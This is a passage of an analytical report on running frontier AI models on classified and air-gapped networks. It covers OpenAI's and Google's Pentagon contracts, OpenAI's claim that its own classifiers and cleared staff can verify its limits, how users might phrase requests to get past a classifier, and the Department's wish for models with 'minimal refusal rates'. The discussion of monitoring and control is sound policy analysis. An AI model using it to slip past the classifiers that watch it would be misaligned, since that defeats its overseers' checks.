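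Keating also asked the staff whether they feared AI itself. Officials in the other deployments have seldom answered that question in public. Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons, rejected the comparison with Skynet, the system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Geoff Fairchild, a deputy director of the AI office, said he had no estimate of the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe and didn't think he had ever discussed it with colleagues. People who work on nuclear weapons have reasons to reassure a visiting reporter, but the laboratory seems unlikely to have isolated the model out of fear of what it might do if a deputy director of its AI office had never discussed the subject.

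OpenAI described its safety role only briefly. For the laboratories' nuclear security work, it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from researchers with security clearances. It did not mention classifiers or monitoring, and it has not said whether it reduced o3's refusals before delivery, as Anthropic did for Claude Gov. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), published that December, confirmed that the company's models were running on Venado but added nothing about safeguards there.

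### What OpenAI agreed with the Department of Defense

OpenAI signed its agreement with the Department on 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published a day later, lists three uses the company would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. Anthropic had insisted on limits much like the first two, but OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause that Anthropic had refused, and said it would enforce its limits mainly by other means.

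Most of these safeguards are technical. OpenAI's models will run only in a cloud, not on edge devices, which are computers at the place of use, such as inside a drone. OpenAI will not supply a model without safety training or with its "guardrails off". It keeps full discretion over the safety stack and will run and update the classifiers itself. Cleared OpenAI engineers will work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop", a phrase the company does not define.

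OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, so a cloud-only contract rules such weapons out. The argument is good when applied to a drone that has to keep working while an enemy jams its radio. It is weaker for a drone with a reliable connection, because a model in a data centre could receive an image, choose a target and send it back within seconds. A cloud model could also draw up a list of targets for simpler software on the weapon to attack. The cloud-only restriction makes some autonomous weapons impractical, but preventing others depends on the contract and the safety stack.

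The ban on edge devices is unusual because it limits where a model may run based on what people might do with it there. It also rules out a kind of isolation, since a copy aboard a drone would be cut off from everyone, including OpenAI. OpenAI wants its models on networks where its classifiers and staff can also operate.

### "Lawful" and "intentionally"

The contract's wording is narrower than OpenAI's three limits. OpenAI says it will not allow its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract says the system will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. For testing requirements, it cites Directive 3000.09, the Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, which sets conditions for autonomous weapons but does not ban them. If the Department's policy allowed a weapon to fire without a person's approval, the contract's weapons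 clause would not stop an OpenAI model from directing it. The contract also reserves other high-stakes decisions for people only where existing rules already do.

The 27 February text required intelligence work involving private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and with several laws and orders on intelligence. It also banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but an agency could argue that monitoring any number of people was constrained if done under an internal approval procedure.

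The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* concludes that the contract allows any use the government considers legal. That objection is strongest for secret programmes, since government lawyers may be the only people who assess whether one is legal for years. Anthropic made a related objection that existing law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. For example, an agency can buy location records from a data broker, and a model can use millions of them to work out where each person lives, works and worships.

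OpenAI replied that the Department regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it, and that the contract made this explicit. It also said the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that a later change in the law would not loosen the limits.

The published wording only partly supports the second reply. It cites a specific version of only one authority, the directive of 25 January 2023. The other clauses refer to "applicable law" or name statutes without dates, and a lawyer could easily read them to mean the law in force when the Department uses the system. Another part of the contract may specify the date as of which the law applies, but OpenAI has published only extracts.

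The first reply was soon out of date, because on 2 March OpenAI announced language that it and the Department had added "to make our principles as clear as possible". The new text states that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence applies this to deliberate tracking and monitoring, including with personal data the government has bought. The ban therefore now covers the purchased records in the example above, at least if the office sets out to track Americans. In one respect the addition is broader than OpenAI's own limit, since it covers domestic surveillance in general and not only mass surveillance.

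But the word "intentionally" leaves a gap. American intelligence agencies aim much of their collection at foreigners abroad, and they also pick up the messages of Americans who talk to those foreigners. If an analyst asked a model to summarize such a collection, the model might describe hundreds of Americans whom nobody had intended to monitor. The second sentence leaves the same gap because it prohibits only "deliberate" tracking. The Department has a fair reason for the qualification, since without it one American's name in a foreign intelligence file could put an analyst in breach of contract. The contract could have met that concern and closed more of the gap by limiting what analysts may do with information about Americans after a model finds it.

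The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services under this agreement, and that any service to them would need a new agreement. This excludes the most obvious customers for surveillance, but the military commands have their own intelligence staff, and OpenAI did not say that the exclusion covers them. Intelligence agencies had also gained approved access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's top secret cloud in January 2025, and the published additions don't mention those sales.

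OpenAI generally answers such doubts by saying that the contract is only one layer of protection. It said it was confident that neither mass surveillance nor autonomous weapons could result, given its safety stack, the contract and existing law, with its own staff as further assurance. The strength of that answer depends on how well the safety stack works behind an air gap.

### Whether OpenAI can verify its limits

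OpenAI says its deployment will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", in part by running and updating classifiers. Running and updating them both involve moving information, but in different directions.

OpenAI can probably update the classifiers on the classified network, because doing so takes no secrets out of it. If OpenAI learns from its public service that users have found a way of phrasing requests that gets past a classifier, it can train a new version on unclassified examples and send the file to the classified network through a controlled transfer, like any other software. DISA's rules on significant changes might delay the update, though a new classifier could count as routine. OpenAI has not explained how often it will send updates or whether the Department may reject one.

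Alerts are harder because the useful ones describe what somebody typed. If a classifier flags a secret prompt, a record that quotes or summarizes it is secret too, so OpenAI can't send that record over the internet to its offices. A cleared employee can read it inside the classified environment, or an official can approve the release of some part of it, such as the number of alerts each week. A change in that number might show that something had changed, but not what people were doing.

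To read these records, an OpenAI employee needs both a clearance and a job that requires access to them, and in practice the government decides whether the job does. Officials restrict the most sensitive programmes to short lists of named people. If the Department left OpenAI's staff off such a list, they could not see work in which a violation could stay hidden longest.

An employee who found a violation could tell cleared executives, the Department's inspector general or the relevant committees of Congress, but not the press or colleagues without clearances. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but some of the people making that decision might not be allowed to see the evidence. The same restriction slows improvements to the classifiers. Engineers learn most from the requests a classifier missed, but to use them they would have to train the new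 version inside the classified environment or write unclassified imitations.

The number of alerts also affects how many cleared staff OpenAI needs to review them. Suppose users send a million requests a day and 100 of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the bad requests and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others would produce 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. At five minutes each, reading them would take roughly 91 hours a day, which is a full day's work for 12 cleared people. OpenAI could flag fewer requests, but it would then miss more violations. It has not published how many cleared staff it has assigned.

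Even with access to every prompt, OpenAI could not tell whether the Department was keeping to the contract. A classifier can detect a request to rank targets, but it can't determine whether an officer will review the list before anyone fires. If an analyst is matching phone numbers with locations, it can detect that too, but not whose phones they are or whether a court has approved the search. The word "intentionally" also makes the limit depend on what a user had in mind. To check any of this, OpenAI's staff would need to question users and read legal documents, and the published terms don't promise that they can do either.

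"Independently" is therefore too strong a word, because OpenAI would be checking the Department's conduct on a network the Department controls, with staff whose access the Department approves. The arrangement could still be much better than Anthropic's, under which Anthropic could not see how the Department used its model. If cleared OpenAI staff can read even some of the alerts, they might notice a pattern. The Department also has a reason to cooperate, because the same classifiers could catch an employee who used the model to spy on a former spouse.

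OpenAI has not said whether its classifiers can block an answer or only flag it. If they can only flag it, a prohibited request succeeds and someone may find out only afterward. If they can block it, OpenAI's software could mistakenly stop a lawful request in the middle of an operation, which is close to the power that Pete Hegseth said no supplier would ever have. The Department was thinking about refusals that month and may have insisted on terms that prevent this.

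### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept published parts of a contract it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The contract was an updated version, numbered P00003, of OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement with the Department. It required OpenAI, among other things, to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security problems, and defined these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

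OpenAI said it had never agreed to this. Its spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier draft by the Department, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the Department had agreed to remove it. Department spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. His denial is narrower than OpenAI's because it would be true even if the phrase had been in a contract that a later version replaced.

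The government's handling of the document makes the denials harder to accept. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nothing in the released papers was marked as a draft. When reporters asked the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon whether this was the final version, the lawyer confirmed that it was. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer while the Department investigated. An official named Trevor Tiedeman suggested that there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing", promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

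A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day, but not which text it accepted, because a draft and a final contract can carry the same number. Large bureaucracies sometimes release the wrong file, and a lawyer given that file might well confirm it in good faith. OpenAI also has a reason to be accurate, because its denial is specific enough that the signed contract could prove it false. The released text was probably a draft, but the government could have established this by producing the signed version.

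It is undisputed that the Department wanted models that would rarely refuse, since OpenAI itself says the Department proposed the clause. P00003 may have concerned unclassified work, since it came shortly before reports that OpenAI would supply a large unclassified platform with many of its usual restrictions removed. The Department expanded the agreement to classified networks three weeks later. That contract, dated 27 February, still has the heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

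Judging by the heading, the Department was probably going to receive a special version of OpenAI's models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant few safeguards or none. That may be too broad, because a developer can train a model to refuse less and still put classifiers and human reviewers around it. Some reduction in refusals is also unavoidable for military work, since the public version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes.

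But if the Mission Models do refuse much less, the other safeguards must prevent more misuse. OpenAI's public promise would not necessarily rule out such models. The company said it would not supply models without safety training or remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance, but a model could have safety training, refuse very little and run behind classifiers. In the same post, OpenAI criticized other laboratories for reducing their guardrails in national security work and relying on usage policies. Outsiders cannot tell how far OpenAI has reduced its own guardrails without seeing the blacked-out text.

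Khlaaf also worried that private companies now help to decide the limits on a state's use of force, although this is in tension with her first concern. She regards setting those limits as the state's obligation. Hegseth, too, objected to suppliers setting them, but he wanted fewer limits. If the developer should not decide and the Department can't be trusted to, the limits would have to come from Congress or the courts.

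### Who holds the weights and who runs the safeguards

The two arrangements give OpenAI different kinds of control:

| | Venado at Los Alamos | Agreement of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the weights | The laboratory's own supercomputer | A classified cloud, whose operator OpenAI did not name |
| Users | Scientists at three weapons laboratories | The Department, apart from its intelligence agencies |
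| Limits on use | Review of selected nuclear security uses by cleared OpenAI researchers | All lawful purposes, with the exclusions described above |
| Classifiers and monitoring | No public information | Run and updated by OpenAI, by its own account |
| OpenAI staff who may see prompts | No public information | Some cleared staff, to an unknown extent |

Los Alamos has both the weights of o3 and the machine that runs them, Venado. If OpenAI objected to how the model was used, it could withdraw its advisers and withhold the next model, but it would have to rely on the laboratory to delete its copy. OpenAI has less need for technical control there because the users are a few specialized institutions whose work it can discuss in advance. Such discussions would not be practical for a military department with millions of staff.

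OpenAI may be able to stop the cloud service, depending on who operates the servers. In March 2026 the company agreed to sell its models for classified work through Amazon. If the February agreement also uses Amazon's cloud, Amazon's staff hold the weights and could keep the model running after OpenAI objected, unless Amazon's contract with OpenAI forbids it. If OpenAI's cleared engineers operate the service, they could probably shut it down.

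In that case, the Department gave OpenAI a power it had accused Anthropic of having. On the day it announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, it signed with OpenAI, which intended to run and update the software between soldiers and the model. Officials may have negotiated limits on OpenAI's discretion that neither side has published, or they may have trusted OpenAI more because it had accepted "all lawful purposes".

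## Google's air-gapped Gemini and the demand from allied governments

Microsoft and Amazon built classified clouds for US agencies and added other developers' models to them. Google also sells a version of its cloud that runs on racks of servers in the customer's own building and never has to connect to Google. Customers have been able to run Gemini on it since 2025. Foreign governments and private companies can buy it too. American classification rules do not bind most of them, so their reasons for wanting isolation are a useful comparison with the Pentagon's.

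### How the air-gapped cloud works

Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) comes in connected and air-gapped versions. For the air-gapped version, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, Google surveys the customer's site for space, power and cooling and draws up a design, and a hardware maker ships the finished racks. Staff carry the software in on a portable drive and verify it by checksum.

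Google does not need a connection to manage the system afterwards. Google Cloud's data sheet *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* describes the product as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". On-site hardware holds the keys that encrypt the customer's stored data.

Google announced in April 2025 that it would bring Gemini to Google Distributed Cloud (GDC). According to Shirodkar's *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (2025), customers who had to keep data on their own premises had been limited to open-weight models, often on systems they assembled themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro became generally available on air-gapped GDC that August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first proprietary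 frontier model that companies could run on their own premises. Los Alamos received the weights of OpenAI's o3 at about the same time, but under a special arrangement, not as a product on general sale.

Shirodkar advertised Gemini models that could analyse a million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text) at once, but Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview* gave a limit of 32,000 tokens for the air-gapped version in September 2025. That is roughly 24,000 English words, enough for a long report but not for a case file of several thousand pages.

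Google kept the tools, however. Shirodkar promised a search tool for GDC that connects to common office systems such as SharePoint and returns only documents the user has permission to see. A year later, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced a design for agents that write code and analyse data inside the customer's boundary. The December 2025 release of the air-gapped software also changed a default so that traffic to and from new organizations (separate sections for different groups of users) bypasses the intrusion detection service (Google Cloud, 2025). Customers may have good reasons to inspect that traffic some other way, but Google would be unlikely to relax inspection inside the air gap by default if it saw the gap as a way to contain Gemini.

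### Protecting the weights from the customer

Google had to protect Gemini's weights from its own customers, a problem Microsoft did not have with GPT-4. Microsoft ran the machines that held GPT-4's weights, whereas a GDC customer has the machines on its own premises and might try to copy the weights from them. An air gap does not prevent theft by someone who already has access to the machines.

Google uses confidential computing for protection, in which the chips encrypt a program's memory so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. SiliconANGLE reported that GDC supports this on both ordinary processors and GPUs, the specialized chips that run the model. NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs, says the technique keeps customers' prompts private and lets the model's owner guard against unauthorized access or tampering.

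Google's most detailed explanation of the mechanism covers the connected form. Gemini runs in a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off section of the server with encrypted memory. Remote attestation checks that the server is running the approved software. In systems of this kind, the processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. A verifier elsewhere compares the fingerprint with the expected one. If somebody had altered the software to write the weights to a disk, the fingerprint would differ, and the verifier could withhold the key needed to decrypt the model.

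In the connected version, Google Cloud maintains this check over a constant internet connection. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* lists the model weights among the things this protects.

An air-gapped site has no network connection to Google, so it needs another way to handle verification, such as a verifier inside the isolated network. The customer would then physically possess both the verifier and the model. Google would learn of an attempted theft only if someone reported it or an inspector found signs of it.

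| | GDC connected | GDC air-gapped |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The customer's own, to Google's specification | Supplied by Google |
| Connection to Google | Constant | None |
| Effect of losing the internet | Gemini stops after 30 minutes | None |
| Software updates | Managed by Google | Carried in on portable storage |
| Text Gemini can take in at once | 128,000 tokens (2.5 Flash) | 32,000 tokens (September 2025) |

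The connected form therefore gives Google something close to the off switch that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of having. This rules it out for governments that worry about being cut off, though those that only want to keep their documents on site could still accept it.

In April 2026 Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, began offering Gemini on a single Dell server with eight Nvidia GPUs. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) described the server as fully disconnected from the internet and from Google. Dave Driggers, Cirrascale's chief executive, said the model's weights exist only in temporary memory and are lost when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the server, it shuts down, records the violation and must be returned to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

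This server closely resembles the connected version, for which Google also specifies one Dell server with eight Nvidia GPUs. Driggers said that Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware, whereas Sambi says the air-gapped version runs on hardware from Google. Cirrascale says it offers Gemini both connected and air-gapped, so Driggers may have meant a newer version that doesn't need a constant connection. It would still be useful for a buyer who needs a real air gap to ask what the server does after 31 minutes offline.

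The claim about temporary memory also needs explaining. If the server keeps no copy of the weights on disk, a power cut at an isolated site would leave the customer without a model until somebody brought another copy. An encrypted copy on disk would prevent this, but then the weights would not vanish completely when the power went off.

### How updates arrive

Driggers says the Cirrascale server can connect briefly to Google over a private line to get a new version of Gemini. While connected, it is not air-gapped under the CNSS definition, which rules out a physical connection. For customers who can never connect, technicians erase the old server and replace it with a new one that already has the new model on it. This is simple for a single machine but expensive for a large installation.

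The rest of the software also needs updates. Google's December 2025 air-gapped release fixed more than 90 listed security flaws, some with catalogue numbers from 2021 and 2022. Google recommended that customers on older versions install an intermediate version and a hotfix first. The offline instructions packaged with the release were out of date, so customers who relied on them had to download a corrected set.

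An isolated site kept flaws until staff finished this work, though a connected system could have removed them sooner. The air gap makes such flaws harder to exploit from outside but protects less against a dishonest employee or a misbehaving agent already on the network.

### The agreement with the Pentagon

Shirodkar wrote that by April 2025 the air-gapped product was authorized for American secret and top secret work. In a post about a contract with the Defense Department's AI office, Google Cloud described the IL6 authorization as recent and the top secret authorization as older. The secret approval Shirodkar mentioned may have come from an authority other than DISA. In both posts, the approvals cover GDC, the platform Gemini runs on.

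A year later Google agreed to broad terms for using the model itself. 9to5Google's *Google’s updated Pentagon deal uses Gemini for ‘any lawful government purpose’* noted that Google already supplied Gemini for unclassified government data. On 27 April 2026 Google amended its contract to cover classified networks, shortly before the Department announced agreements with eight companies in May. Tom's Hardware reported that Cameron Stanley, the Department's AI chief, said avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority. GDC is the likely platform for this work because it already has the necessary authorizations.

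The terms of Google's Pentagon deal are known mainly from a report by The Information, which relied on an unnamed source, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The contract says the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. But Google can't veto the government's uses, as Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* also reported.

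Because Google has no veto, the surveillance and weapons language is closer to a statement of shared intentions than to a limit Google can enforce. Google might still have a claim in court if the Department ignored that language, depending on the exact text. But Google would first have to find out, and it would not see the prompts on an air-gapped network.

Built In considers the language similar to that of OpenAI's agreement, while Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) calls Google's contract more permissive. These descriptions are compatible because both companies accepted lawful use and named similar exclusions, but OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards, while Google reportedly agreed to change its own on request.

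How much that concession matters depends on which safeguards the contract covers. Commercial customers can already loosen some of Gemini's content filters, so a duty to help a military customer do so is not very unusual. If the duty also covers refusals that Google trained into the weights, the Department could require a different model without those refusals, which are the one safeguard that Anthropic could still be sure of delivering in an isolated copy.

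Google told the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) that it was proud to support national security alongside other leading laboratories. Close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's leadership had given way to a similar protest over Project Maven but went ahead this time. However, Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that in February Google had left a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Google can still choose its projects, but it has much less control over how the Pentagon uses a general model after delivery.

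### Secrecy and sovereignty

Foreign governments have their own secrecy rules, so a foreign buyer of an air-gapped cloud may want the same thing the Pentagon wants. It may also want protection from the supplier and the supplier's government. Vendors call both "sovereignty". Breaking Defense's *Joint Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* describes a sovereign cloud as one under strict local control, usually with its main equipment in the country and often run by a local company. Such a cloud can still be connected to the internet. The article cites a 2025 report by the British defence institute RUSI, which found little agreement within NATO on what the word means.

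One way to separate the two motives is to ask whether the buyer would still want the air gap if a trusted domestic company supplied the software. Secret documents would need it whoever the supplier was. If the buyer fears that Washington might order Google to stop the service or hand over data, a domestic supplier would remove most of the reason for isolation.

NATO's purchase is the clearest case of an air-gapped sale. In November 2025 the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) chose the air-gapped version of GDC for the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, where NATO and Ukrainian staff study lessons from the war with Russia. Google Cloud (2025) put the contract at several million dollars and said the centre would use the system for classified work, with integration to follow in the coming months. Breaking Defense noted that the air-gapped version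 includes Gemini and machine translation, though not necessarily everything in Google's public cloud. Neither account establishes that the centre's staff use Gemini.

Google and NCIA gave different reasons for the design. Google stressed sovereignty, saying the data would stay under NCIA's direct control and on NATO territory. Antonio Calderon, NCIA's chief technology officer, emphasized security and the standards "required to protect highly sensitive data". He did not mention independence from an American supplier, but his statement appeared in Google's own press release, where the subject would have been awkward. Because the work is classified, the need for secrecy is enough to explain the purchase.

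The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) is also seeking commercial cloud providers for its Protected Business Network. NCIA's *Commercial Cloud Service Provider Marketplace* (2026) gives January 2027 as the expected award date. If the network turns out to have an internet connection, NATO, like the Pentagon, will be basing how isolated a network is on how sensitive its data is.

The British Ministry of Defence signed a sovereign cloud contract with Google several months before NATO did. Computer Weekly's *Google wins multimillion-pound contract to supply sovereign cloud services to Nato* called the two deals similar, so it is plausible that at least part of the British system is air-gapped. But the word "sovereign" alone doesn't establish that, and the comparison doesn't show that the ministry bought Gemini or why it chose Google.

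In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement for access to the models of Mistral AI, a Paris company. The models would run on French infrastructure to keep data and technology under national control. Using a domestic supplier gives the ministry much of the control that a foreign buyer of American software gets from an air gap. French hosting does not by itself make a system air-gapped. Secret work would still need an isolated network, but the ministry could use the same models on a connected one for ordinary administration.

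In Luxembourg, Google provides the hardware and software for a disconnected cloud, and the state-linked company LuxConnect provides the data centres. The local firm Telindus installs, maintains and updates the system. Telindus' *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* calls this "sovereign operationality". Google's employees have no routine role in running the service, so the customer relies on people under Luxembourg's jurisdiction even though the technology is American.

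Three government agencies in Singapore, a close American security partner but not a treaty ally, were among the first to adopt Gemini on GDC. Google Cloud says the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, part of the defence ministry, had earlier agreed to pilot the air-gapped version for defence and security work. Ang Chee Wee, chief AI officer of the agency that supplies technology to Singapore's police and other home security services, cited data residency and compliance as reasons for using the product. Data residency means keeping data in a particular country or building, which does not require an air gap.

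### What a gap protects a foreign buyer from

If the US government ordered Google to stop serving a European ministry that used the connected form of Gemini, Google could end the connection and the model would stop half an hour later. The air-gapped form would still be working the next morning. The air gap would also help if an American court demanded the ministry's files. US law can oblige American companies to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad, but Google would have no access to files on the air-gapped system.

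In the longer term, the ministry would still depend on Google. It would receive no further releases like the one in December 2025, and no newer versions of Gemini. When GPUs failed, it would have to find replacements that worked with the software. An air gap replaces an immediate shutdown with a slow decline, which may leave enough time to move to another supplier. Breaking Defense reported unease in Europe about reliance on American technology companies, and the NATO contract reduces only part of that reliance.

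A foreign ministry may fear that Google could disable its model during a war, as American officials feared Anthropic could. It may also worry that Google answers to the American government. The ministry would have the same reasons to isolate an American database.

### Private customers

Private companies that have no classified documents are also interested in air-gapped systems. Driggers told VentureBeat that financial companies top Cirrascale's list of interested customers. He said regulators require them to keep control of their systems and that "it's got to be air gap". He also named drug research, medical data, and businesses in countries where Google has no data centre and the law bars data from leaving.

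Driggers was selling the product and named no bank that had bought it, so his account is better evidence of what sellers expect than of what banks have installed. In April 2026 he predicted that major banks would "finally" adopt systems of this kind towards the end of the year, which implies that few had done so by then.

The companies that Google does name have more varied reasons for running Gemini on their own premises. The Japanese telecommunications company KDDI was among the first customers for Gemini on GDC. Samsung SDS, the information technology arm of the South Korean group, uses Gemini to predict when factory equipment will need maintenance and check quality. Its chief executive, Junhee Lee, told Google that running the model locally avoided the delay of sending sensor data to a distant cloud and kept the company's intellectual property under its control. TechTarget also cites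 cost as a reason to run a model on one's own premises.

Most of these are reasons to keep a server on site, but only some are reasons to disconnect it. A factory gets faster answers from a local server even if that server contacts Google every few minutes. A bank that must keep customer records in one country can also use the connected version. Demand for a complete air gap is probably strongest among customers who fear an intrusion, distrust the supplier or have a regulator that requires one, but there is much less public evidence of their purchases than of general demand for local hardware.

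## The 2026 agreements with eight companies, and open-weight models

Google's classified agreement with the Department of Defense extended work Google had started in July 2025, when the Department hired four frontier developers to build prototypes. In May 2026 the Department announced that eight companies would put AI on its classified networks. Two of them, NVIDIA and the startup Reflection, publish the weights of their models, which leaves them almost no control over how the Department runs those models.

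### The prototype contracts of July 2025

The Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded the four contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's company, which makes the Grok models). Its announcement of 14 July set a ceiling of $200 million for each contract, but the Department may spend far less (CDAO, 2025). The contracts database HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement at up to $1,999,999, about a hundredth of the announced figure, so the ceilings are a poor guide to how much AI the Department bought.

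*Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the companies were to develop agents for national security missions. OpenAI gave milder examples, such as improving health care for service members and sorting through purchasing data. It also said that every use had to be consistent with its usage policies, but eight months later it accepted use for "all lawful purposes".

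OpenAI's award was a "prototype other transaction agreement", according to DefenseScoop. Congress created this form of contract to attract companies that avoid ordinary defence work. Most federal procurement regulations do not apply to it, so the two sides can negotiate almost every term. If the Department chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, the Department can award a production contract without a new competition, so even a small prototype agreement can lead to a large deployment.

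The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of these contracts through a lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted. All four companies agreed to exchange information with the Department. The Department could give them test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would brief officials on how their models performed and what future models might do, comment on the Department's AI strategy, and take part in simulated crises.

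The shared text also listed "autonomous systems", along with intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, as an area in which the companies would refine their models. Anthropic signed this too, though it later refused to let the Department use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that such language casts doubt on the limits the companies claim to have set. But "autonomous systems" could also include unarmed supply drones, so Anthropic did not necessarily contradict itself.

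### GenAI.mil

The Department opened GenAI.mil, its AI platform for unclassified work, on 9 December 2025. Joint Base San Antonio reported that Pete Hegseth told the workforce by email that it was available on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors. At first the platform offered only a government version of Gemini, approved for IL5. In *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Lopez quotes Hegseth telling everyone to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately".

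The platform had 1.7 million users by early July 2026, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). That is more than half of the Department's personnel, but the figure doesn't measure how many use the platform regularly. MeriTalk reported that the Department was still giving the figure as "more than 1.7 million" on 31 August, so growth had probably slowed.

The number of agents is harder to interpret. In May the Department claimed that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, but in September an official complained of being unable to build any there. They may have meant different things by "agent". On many chat platforms, an agent is a chatbot with saved instructions and files. The official wanted software that could work inside an email inbox, and GenAI.mil gave outside programs no way to connect to its models.

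The cases of ChatGPT and Grok show that a model announced for the platform may not yet be available on it. In February, Breaking Defense (2026) described Grok as added three days before Christmas and ChatGPT as being deployed, but both went live only on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). OpenAI had expected to be ready in early July, and Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) described months of security testing before the launch. Claude was also due to join the platform until the dispute with Anthropic ended that plan.

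A former defence official told Nextgov that preparing a model for GenAI.mil was "arduous". Staff have to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, gather the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask. Breaking Defense called clearance for secret and top secret data "a much higher hurdle".

### What the Department announced on 1 May 2026

The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, covers Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which took over xAI early in 2026. The companies were to deploy AI at IL6 and IL7 for "lawful operational use". Oracle joined a few hours after the first seven and described its agreement in nearly the same words, as one for "lawful use" (Oracle, 2026).

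A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were already on contract and others were still finalizing the details. The Department did not disclose deployment dates or payments. Breaking Defense nevertheless described the companies' AI as approved for both levels. DefenseScoop could not confirm this in *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

Some of these arrangements also predated the announcement. OpenAI confirmed that its agreement was the one it had already announced, according to *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (Finley and O'Brien, 2026). Google had amended its contract four days earlier. Amazon and Microsoft had run classified clouds for years, and Finley and O'Brien could not tell whether the new agreements changed much for them. NVIDIA and Reflection were the newcomers to classified work.

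The agreements are much better documented than actual use of the companies' models. In June the Department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By 10 September, Emil Michael had told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them", Vincent reported.

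Michael had led the fight with Anthropic and offered no measurements, so his remarks are weak evidence about quality. They are better evidence that ChatGPT and Grok were running in Maven, since thousands of users would have known if they weren't. According to MyJoyOnline, two people familiar with the Department's use of AI told the BBC in early October that some military departments had adopted OpenAI's tools more widely in recent months.

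| Company | What it supplies | Reported use of its AI on classified networks by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud services, including other developers' models | In use before the agreement |
| Microsoft | Cloud services, including OpenAI's models | In use before the agreement |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and related models | In Maven by September |
| SpaceX | Grok | In Maven by September |
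| Google | Gemini and cloud services | Under test in June |
| NVIDIA | Chips and open-weight models | Not reported |
| Oracle | Cloud services | Not reported |
| Reflection | Open-weight models | Not reported |

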